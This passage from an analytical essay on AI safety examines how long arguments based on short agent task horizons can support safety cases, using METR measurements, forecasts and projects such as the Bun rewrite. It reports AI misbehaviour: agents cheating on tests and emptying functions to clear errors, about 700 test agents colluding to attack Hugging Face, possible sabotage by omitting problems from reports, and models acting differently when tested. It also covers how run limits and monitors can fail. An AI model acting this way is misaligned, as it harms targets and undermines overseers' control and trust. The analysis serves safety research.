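The rows for 80% are more relevant to the automation of AI research, and OpenAI's data are unusually direct evidence because they come from AI research itself. An agent that can reliably do only a quarter of an hour of work can't replace a research department, but it can still help supervised researchers work faster, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest. Short horizons on real work are therefore much stronger evidence against full automation than against a dangerous acceleration.

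### Whether harmful projects are messy

METR's list of differences also helps in judging which dates apply to a given threat. Much of a cyberattack resembles a task with clear scoring. An attacker can often practise on a copy of the software, where mistakes have no consequences, and can run malicious code to see whether it works. Agents may do better on tasks like these than METR's average suggests.

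Avoiding capture is much closer to messy work. Fraud investigators change their methods, and a rogue agent has no program to check whether one of them has become suspicious. The agent also has to make a limited budget last. Deceiving a person over several weeks also provides little clear feedback, because politeness and belief can look alike in an email. OpenAI's success rates may even be too high for such work, since its researchers want their agents to succeed and an investigator doesn't.

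The date when short horizons stop being a safety argument depends heavily on whether they are measured on easily checked tasks or real research tasks. Redwood Research estimated that horizons on easily checked tasks are 20 times as long as METR's average. If that is right, and horizons on real research tasks are one-eighteenth of the average, the two differ by a factor of 360. That is about eight and a half doublings, or almost three years if horizons double every four months.

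Most catastrophic projects would probably include both messy and less messy work. Suppose one requires 40 hours of breaking into systems, at which an agent succeeds half the time, and then 40 hours of staying ahead of investigators. OpenAI's October curve gives a success rate of about 13% for real work of that length, so the chance of completing both parts is around 6%. If a human accomplice takes over the second part and does it well, the chance rises towards 50%. The messy part may therefore provide little protection against misuse, because people can do it themselves.

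Sabotage inside an AI company may also involve little messy work. OpenAI's agents succeeded most often at monitoring training runs, where a harmful agent might only have to leave a problem out of its report. It would already have the access it needed, and the people around it would cooperate with it.

A developer can rely on the later expiry dates only after showing that every route to a catastrophe includes a long stretch of messy work that the agent can't avoid or hand to a person. Showing this for the most obvious route isn't enough, because the agent may find another that consists mostly of programming and hacking.

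## Clock time, and many short episodes together

A developer whose agents can already do long projects might still rely on short episodes for safety by stopping every run after, say, eight hours. The safety argument then rests on how the developer runs the agents instead of on what they are able to do. Whether it works depends on how much an agent gets done before the stop and whether the next run can continue that work.

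### How much work fits into a run

A 16-hour time horizon means 16 hours of what METR (2026) calls "serial human labor", not 16 hours of running. The speed ratio converts one into the other:

speed ratio = human time of the work completed ÷ clock time of the run

At a speed ratio of 10, an agent does 20 human hours of work in a two-hour run. Even a two-hour limit would then allow as much work as the 20-hour level that METR once treated as the minimum for danger.

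Good measurements of the ratio are scarce. METR says only "several times faster", because exact times vary greatly with the company that runs the model and with the agent's setup. A developer therefore has to measure its own agents, and should include failed runs. If an agent is ten times as fast as a person when it succeeds, but half its runs fail and take just as long, it completes work only five times as fast overall.

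Waiting also lowers the speed ratio. Suppose a ten-hour task includes two hours of waiting for something the agent can't hurry, such as another person's reply. An agent that does the other eight hours of work ten times as fast as a person finishes the task in two hours and 48 minutes, so its speed ratio is about 3.6. Even an infinitely fast agent would only reach 5. For projects like this, a limit on clock time gives lasting protection, because an agent can never do more in eight hours than a person could do in 40.

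Other delays are easy to remove. When Anthropic had a group of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, it found that the agents had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests instead of making progress. Anthropic fixed this by adding an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests. Small changes like this can raise the speed ratio without a new model.

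### When the limit stops binding

Let L be the longest run the developer allows, s the speed ratio, H the agent's horizon and R the required horizon. A task has to be within the agent's ability and fit into the run, so the longest task within reach is the smaller of H and L × s. Once both H and L × s reach R, the run limit no longer protects anyone. If H is still below R, the agent's inability protects people, however long it runs.

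Dividing R by s gives the run length at which a limit on clock time fails:

| Required horizon | Speed ratio 3 | Speed ratio 10 | Speed ratio 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work week (40 hours) | 13 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Work month (167 hours) | 56 hours | 17 hours | 5 hours 30 minutes |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 28 days | 8 days | 67 hours |

Stopping an agent after eight hours prevents it from doing a month of human work if it works 3 or 10 times as fast as a person, but not if it works 30 times as fast. So the limit can become inadequate without anyone changing it. At a ratio of 5, an eight-hour run covers 40 hours of human work. If the company then moves the model to hardware that runs it four times as fast, the same run covers 160 hours, almost a work month. The staff who choose the hardware may not know that a safety case depends on its speed.

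A limit on run time can also stop working gradually. There is no published trend for the speed ratio, but suppose it was 5 in September 2026 and doubles every year. An agent could then do a month's work in an eight-hour run by September 2028, about 16 months after agents reach a one-month horizon on the central projection. The limit would have delayed month-long tasks by those 16 months, as long as the developer kept to it and nothing carried over from one run to the next.

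A developer could limit the number of actions instead, and faster hardware wouldn't weaken that limit. But agents are fast largely because they need fewer actions than people, so better agents would do more work within the same limit. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single count defines a long run. It describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, but the damage came from the only two actions that changed anything outside the agent.

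### Which projects can be split

After a run stops, its code and notes stay on the disk, where the next agent can read them. Many agents can also work at once, each within its limit. At a speed ratio of 10, seven hundred two-hour runs amount to 14,000 hours of human work, or seven work years. Premise 3 is that such runs don't add up to a long project, and whether that is true depends on the project.

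Cotra argues that longer tasks are easier to divide. Debugging one failing test takes about an hour, and having one person read the error message and another change the code would go badly because each step depends on everything before it. A simple browser game takes a day to build and has parts, but the parts keep affecting one another. Several people can usually share a month-long project, and projects that need years of work can nearly always be divided. One possible exception she gives is a mathematician's year-long struggle with a single hard conjecture.

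If long projects are made up of shorter ones, agents that consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size. Some would plan and assign the work, others would carry it out, and all would keep careful records. If "consistently" means four times in five, and horizons keep doubling every four months, agents will reach that level between July and October 2027, depending on the success curve. That is about a year and a half before they could do a year-long project in one piece with the same reliability.

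Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people benefit from a sense of the whole project that no list of tasks captures. She suggests that dividing a six-month project into tasks that workers could do without that sense might take two months. Even then, the required horizon falls from six months to two, which removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months, from the safety margin.

METR's tests can't settle the matter, because every task in them is self-contained, while most months-long human work requires collaboration. METR says it would be unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with the feedback a manager normally gives. A commenter on the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* claims that even a 16-hour test task is basically two eight-hour tasks joined. That is too strong as a general claim, since METR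 tries to exclude tasks that split easily, but it would explain why agents pass some of the long tasks.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, with the same tools, instructions and total computing power in each comparison. On financial analysis, where a coordinating agent could hand out separate parts, a team did 81% better than one agent. On planning in a game, where each step has to respect the earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Agents in a team have to condense the task's history into messages, which loses some of the information a single agent would have.

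Extra agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. This offers limited reassurance, because the short-episode argument is about projects at which a single agent usually fails.

The equal budgets make this a fair test of efficiency, but an attacker may only care whether a team can do what one agent can't, whatever resources that takes. In its own 2025 test, Anthropic found that a lead agent with several helpers did 90% better than a single agent on research questions with many independent parts, such as finding the board members of a whole group of companies. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of 15 times as much text processed, so extra computing power may explain much of that gain. Agents may also get better at teamwork. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Epoch AI expects developers to train models to start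 and coordinate copies of themselves. Today, programmers often fix each helper's role in advance.

Anthropic's compiler project included both kinds of work. While many separate tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent worked on getting a different small program to compile. The agents got stuck when they moved on to the Linux kernel, which is one very large program.

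### A year of work in eleven days

The clearest case of a long project done in short pieces is a rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that he moved its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. He alone supervised about 50 workflows, each a loop in which Claude agents wrote, reviewed and corrected code. He estimates that a small team would have needed a year. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result.

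He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate typical pieces of code, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide for the other agents. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time worked through all 1,448. One agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth corrected them. Compiling the new code produced about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked on next. They then turned to the failing tests, and in two days reduced the number of files with failing tests from 972 to 23.

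If a small team means three to five people, the rewrite would have taken 6,000 to 10,000 hours of human work. The longest measured horizon at the time was around 16 hours. Even if horizons are 20 times as long on easily checked programming, as Redwood Research estimates, the project was about 20 to 30 times too long for one agent, so premise 3 is false for this kind of project.

The pieces also formed a working program. Sumner says that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than any official release, which supports the claim.

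The 11 days contain 264 hours, so the whole group had a speed ratio of about 23 to 38. That is less than one human hour of finished work per hour for each of the 64 agents. The true figure is higher, because often far fewer than 64 were working, but the agents clearly spent much of their effort on checking and repairs. Combining short pieces was wasteful, but it still took 11 days instead of the year Sumner expected, which is 33 times as fast.

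Few projects are as easy to divide as this one. A complete original existed, so nobody had to decide what the program should do. The tests contained a million checks and worked equally well on the old and the new code. Sumner also provided continuity himself, spending most of the 11 days watching the output for problems. Within two minutes of the first full run, agents were undoing one another's work, and he had them change the rules. Later, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones to get rid of the errors, and he changed the instructions again.

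The case therefore counts most against the argument that short task horizons protect against misuse. If Sumner worked 12 hours a day, he put in 132 hours and got at least 45 times as much work from the agents. Someone with a harmful project that splits into short tasks equally well could expect a similar ratio. The case is weaker evidence about agents acting alone, since nobody knows how the rewrite would have gone without him.

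Malo and colleagues describe another fast project, a suite of 12 applications that appeared in 12 days of public development, but they haven't verified that the applications are complete or reliable. The suite is also closer to 12 short projects than to one long one, and Malo and colleagues cite research showing that agents still find it hard to connect the components of large business systems.

### Agents that combined without a supervisor

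In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody had asked them to cooperate. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) noted that the scale was much larger than people had previously believed. A developer therefore can't count on noticing right away that separate runs have started working together.

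The agents divided the work among themselves, and at least one passed its research to a successor. METR concludes that together they reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. This contradicts premise 3 more directly than the Bun rewrite does, because the agents organised themselves.

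The incident is strong evidence that isolated runs can join up, but much weaker evidence about how much they can achieve together, and it doesn't show that they can complete a catastrophic project. During the days METR examined, the agents never achieved their overall goal of finding a general way to cheat on the test. Their coordination sometimes broke down into conflicts, and METR found it difficult to say how much of it helped and how much was a distraction. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

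### What gets lost between runs

Defenders of premise 3 can reply that every handover is another chance for a mistake that later agents build on. The July agents, for example, believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers, and hundreds of them worked for days to get around a check that OpenAI had never put in place.

Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The mistake that led to the failure typically came in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of runs, something contradicted the mistake before the end, but usually no agent acted on it. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but the response never removed the error. Restarting from an earlier point would often not have helped either, because in 56 runs the mistake was in a plan or policy that the restarted agent would have followed again. An agent that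 inherits a bad plan in its predecessor's notes is in much the same position.

Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their numbers don't show how often handovers go wrong. The runs came from older systems, half of them were short (around 9 or 33 steps, depending on the system), and an AI model did the annotation. But the pattern fits the controlled comparison by Kim and colleagues, in which errors multiplied 17-fold when agents worked separately with no central check and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the results.

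Checking work between runs can greatly improve a long project's chance of success. At a speed ratio of 10, an agent does 80 hours of human work in an eight-hour run, so a work year of 2,000 hours takes 25 runs. If each run has a 5% chance of passing on a mistake that ruins the project, the project's chance of success is 0.95²⁵, or 28%. If checks between runs catch four out of five of these mistakes, the chance of passing one on falls to 1% per run, and the project's chance of success rises to 78%.

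So premise 3 holds best for work that is hard to check. In the Bun rewrite, two reviewers looked at every change, backed up by a million checks. An agent that is slowly winning a person's trust has nothing comparable, and a misjudgement in the first week may stay in its notes until the end. Many parts of a cyberattack are easy to check, more like the Bun rewrite. Wang and colleagues expect independent reviewers and repeated checks against the outside world to catch most of the errors they found, and companies have good commercial reasons to build both. Those improvements would also help agents combine short runs on harmful projects, and nobody has measured how fast the improvements are coming.

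A limit on clock time therefore works only if the developer also controls what outlasts each run. That means erasing or inspecting the notes and code an agent leaves, keeping parallel agents apart, and looking for projects split across many runs that each seem harmless. The Hugging Face attack lost momentum when many runs ended at about the same time, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified, although METR thinks a lack of useful results contributed. If the runs had ended one by one, with the shared messages still in place, the remaining agents could have briefed the replacements.

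## How earlier projections turned out

People have been projecting METR's time horizons forward since March 2025, long enough for a first check of the method. The record is still short, and almost all of the outcomes come from METR's own measurements, so faults in those measurements also affect the check.

### The 2025 range for month-long tasks

When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* came out, the best model had a 50% horizon of just under an hour. METR extended the seven-month trend to 167 hours, a work month, and concluded that agents would reach that horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. The revised version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives mid-2029 as the central date. Its introduction gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, but its discussion ends the range in mid-2030.

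METR chose a month partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long. An agent with a one-month horizon might therefore pick up the background knowledge a job requires. METR also couldn't rule out that such an agent could cause catastrophic harm, even if it succeeded only half the time.

METR estimated the range by making 10,000 random changes to its data for each source of error and noting when each new trend reached a one-month horizon. It varied the tasks, runs and models, tried different ways of fitting the curves, and multiplied each human completion time by a random error. Growth much slower than one doubling every eight months appeared unlikely, so the 80% interval was only about two years wide. But METR warned that the interval left out most of its uncertainty, which came from possible changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real work.

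None of the projected dates has arrived, but agents are far ahead of the trend behind those projections. If horizons had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the best model in September 2026 would have had a horizon of about six hours. GPT-6 Astra's was about 40 hours, which that trend would not have reached until March 2028. Agents would now reach a horizon of one work month in November 2027 even if the doubling time rose to seven months, from the 3.6 months that Faisal reports. The doubling time would have to rise to about a year for them to take until late 2028, so the original range is very probably too late.

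The revised version also contained a better projection. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, the median date was 2027 or even late 2026, which fits the dates calculated from today's horizons. METR had some evidence for this trend, since OpenAI's o3 was significantly above the long-run line, but had little confidence in it because the trend rested on only seven models. Progress turned out to be faster still. METR put the doubling time for 2024 models at 143 days, which would have raised the horizon from o3's 110 minutes to about 21 hours by September 2026, half of what GPT-6 Astra achieved.

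### A safety judgement with a time limit

In its GPT-5 report, METR said how much further models could improve before its conclusions stopped holding, but not how long that would take. It later came to think this was circular, since the capability of future models was what it needed to predict. Its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max therefore covered a fixed period, the next six months.

METR measured the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The estimate fell between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month trends, so METR considered the model on trend.

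METR then considered why its horizon estimate might be too low. Reviewers had found cheating in 14 of 385 runs and scored those as failures. Counting them as successes raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks alone raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, and making both changes raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR said this still seemed "far from concerning", though the top of the interval was close to the 20 hours it considered too short for the risks in question. Direct tests on long projects were more reassuring. The model and an earlier version of it made ten attempts between them, five at each of two programs that would take a person more than 20 hours, and all ten failed.

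For the projection, METR repeatedly resampled its data. From each sample, it estimated a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the preceding years. METR moved the starting date back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using similar models internally, and extended the trend forward. For each future date, it took the horizon that only 2.5% of the samples exceeded, which for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes.

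This was pessimistic about both the starting level and the rate of growth. The horizon would have to double about every three months to get from 2 hours 42 minutes to that figure in the time available. If it started from the top of the interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, it would only have to double every five or six months.

METR concluded that the risk of tenfold research acceleration or rogue replication would stay low over the six months, unless the trend broke. It also noted that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

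The judgement also relied on statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify, for example that the model's abilities were in line with the growth in its training compute and that OpenAI did not depend on the model for critical safety work. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says that the public should not treat the exercise as robust oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on confidential information.

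#### What happened in the next six months

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. According to Lee, its time horizon was half that of Claude Opus 4.6, which puts it at about six hours, well below METR's worst case for April. This check is incomplete because METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February also mentions a measurement of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex, which may have come closer to the worst case, and because METR sometimes skips releases or measures them late.

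Other companies' models came much closer. Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours in February, and the early version of Claude Mythos Preview that METR added in May was at least at 16. These figures aren't directly comparable with the November projection, because the newer task set had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while the March correction lowered Opus 4.6's from 14.5 hours to 12. Undoing both changes puts Opus 4.6 at roughly 9 to 13 hours and Mythos at roughly 12 to 17, if the changes affected both models equally. The best model from any company was therefore about as capable in April as METR's worst case for OpenAI.

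METR's claim was about OpenAI, so this doesn't refute it. But anyone who took the report as a judgement about AI agents in general would have had almost none of the margin they expected. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up from about October 2025, the month before the report, so the break in the trend that METR had warned of may already have begun there.

The time limit itself held up quite well. METR's six months ended in May, which was about the right time for a developer to stop relying on the judgement. Malo and colleagues give a time horizon of 17.4 hours for the strongest model of April 2026, though that is above the range METR considers reliable. At one doubling every four months, the best models would have passed METR's 20 hours in May, or in July if the level is raised to 31 hours to allow for the new task set.

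No catastrophe happened in those six months, but that is only weak evidence that METR was right to call the risk very low. Even if the risk had been one in twenty, a catastrophe would probably not have happened.

The test could also barely have detected the worst case, because the horizon METR had projected for April was close to the longest its tasks could measure in November. To estimate that limit, METR combined the best result by any agent on each task into one imaginary agent, which had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks.

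### What forecasters expected

In his August 2025 review, Greenblatt compared his earlier expectations with events and made new forecasts. At the start of that year, he had thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and no model passed eight hours until Opus 4.6, six months later.

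In response, he forecast slower growth, with horizons doubling around every 170 days for the next two years and reaching two work weeks around the start of 2028. He also lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. In the comments, a reader asked whether he was reading too much into one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible.

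The reader seems to have had a point. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon doubled every 95 to 112 days, depending on the task set used for GPT-5. At that rate, it would double again, from 40 hours to two work weeks, around the end of 2026, a year earlier than Greenblatt forecast.

He gave about a 25% chance that agents would reach 80% success on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, which he calculated would require doublings every 96 days. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6 with a four-month doubling time puts the date between November 2027 and April 2028, depending on the success curve, so the chance now looks closer to 50%. Both his early expectation and his correction were reasonable readings of a few months of data, which is a warning to developers who might extend a safety argument after one disappointing release.

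The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from people with strong forecasting records, asked a panel to forecast the best 80% horizon by the end of 2026. The median forecasts ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours. METR added Mythos to its chart on 8 May with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, so agents passed the lower median almost eight months early. At a four-month doubling time, they would have passed the higher median about three weeks after Mythos. If the ratio between GPT-6 Astra's two horizons is the same as for Mythos, its 80% horizon is about seven hours, twice the higher median.

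Changes to the task set make all these comparisons less certain, but they matter less for the check by Malo and colleagues, which takes every horizon from TH1.1. A line fitted to models from 2023 and 2024 was too low for all eight later record-setters, typically by a factor of 3.6. At one doubling every four months, that is an error of more than seven months, although the last model came out only about 16 months after the line's data ended. Extending the trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a seven-month doubling time gives a similar result. It projects a horizon of about 3 hours for February 2026, when Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours. Malo and colleagues caution that the choice of models and the mix of tasks could explain part of the gap. They also made this check in October 2026, already knowing the later models' results, so it shows that the old trend broke but not that anyone could have predicted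 the break.

### What METR used when horizons became hard to measure

The method behind the November judgement needs a horizon that METR can measure and compare with a fixed level. METR's progress report for December to February described even TH1.1 as "nearly saturated", a month after its introduction. In June, METR's values for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated cheating. Because these values fall on both sides of 20 hours, the horizon alone could have supported either a finding of low risk or the opposite, and a sound judgement about that model needed other evidence.

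METR had already assessed rogue deployments inside AI companies in early 2026 without using a threshold in hours. It had hoped to assess research acceleration using its trials with software developers, but these became unreliable when developers withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up and began running several agents at once. METR therefore tried estimating time savings from records of agents' work. Its autumn study of Anthropic relied on the company's internal data and interviews instead.

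METR also began to study whether people would catch a harmful agent. In one experiment, agents worked on an ordinary task alongside a second, unrelated one, while another model monitored them for signs of the second task. METR measured how detection depended on the relative strength of the two models and on whether the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. It also explored tests of what agents are inclined to do. The main difficulty is that models usually know when someone is testing them, and behave better when they do. Ability tests would have a similar problem if models deliberately underperformed, so METR started to examine how well models could tamper with evaluations.

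These methods correspond to the control and trustworthiness arguments that Clymer and colleagues expected to replace inability arguments. Evaluators can use them to assess things that a time horizon doesn't measure, such as whether staff would notice sabotage. But none of the methods has a scale with a known doubling time, so they can't be used to predict when a judgement will stop holding. After its assessment in early 2026, METR said only that rogue deployments would probably become much more robust within months.

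A newer measure might restore a scale. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the AI is cheaper, and above it the person is. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, the six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure avoids the shortage of long tasks because one open-ended problem can be worked on with any budget. So far it has been tested on only one project, and nobody has worked out what budget would correspond to a dangerous ability. Kinniment and colleagues returned to time horizons in November with longer tasks, alongside the new tests of judgement.

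### Whether the errors pointed the same way

The most common error was using too long a doubling time, which made the 2025 range, Greenblatt's forecast and the line fitted to older models too slow. The panel also expected too little progress. Only Greenblatt's hopes for early 2025 overestimated the speed of progress. The four underestimates are not independent, because they all concern the same burst of progress and METR's measurements of it. They are good evidence that growth sped up after 2024, but weaker evidence that forecasts made now will also be too slow.

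Wide intervals make it hard to judge how accurate a projection was, though they don't favour either direction. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so METR's 20-hour margin could have been still comfortable in February 2026 or already gone.

The shortage of long tasks has a more one-sided effect. Malo and colleagues adopted METR's 16-hour cut-off, which removes only high values and so makes projected dates later. That is the dangerous direction for a safety argument, because agents could reach a given time horizon sooner than projected.

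Forecasters underestimated how fast test results would improve. Naam found that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks grew slowly, which points to the opposite error, that people who took test results as a measure of real work overestimated what agents could do. These two errors partly offset each other for catastrophes that require messy work, but not for those that require mostly programming and hacking.

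The most accurate projections were deliberately pessimistic or based on the fastest recent trend. METR's worst case for OpenAI was close to what the best model from any company achieved. The 2024–2025 trend was still too slow, but it gave a far more accurate date for reaching a work-month task horizon than the long-run trend did.

| Made | Source | Method | Projection | Outcome by November 2026 |
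|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* | Seven-month doubling time | Work month at 50% between late 2028 and early 2031 | Open, but probably too late; 2027 at current rates |
| 2025, revised | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | Trend of 2024–2025 only | Work month at 50% in 2027 or even late 2026 | Open, and still plausible |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | 170-day doubling time | Two work weeks at 50% around the start of 2028 | Open; about a year early at current rates |
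| November 2025 | METR | Near-worst case from OpenAI's past growth | At most 13 h 25 min for OpenAI by April 2026 | GPT-5.2 at about 6 h; best model from any company at 16 h or more |
| Published 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | Median forecasts of a panel | Best 80% horizon of 3 to 3.5 h by the end of 2026 | 3 h 6 min on 8 May 2026 |
| October 2026, in hindsight | Malo and colleagues | Line through models of 2023–2024 | Horizons of eight later models | All eight higher, typically by a factor of 3.6 |
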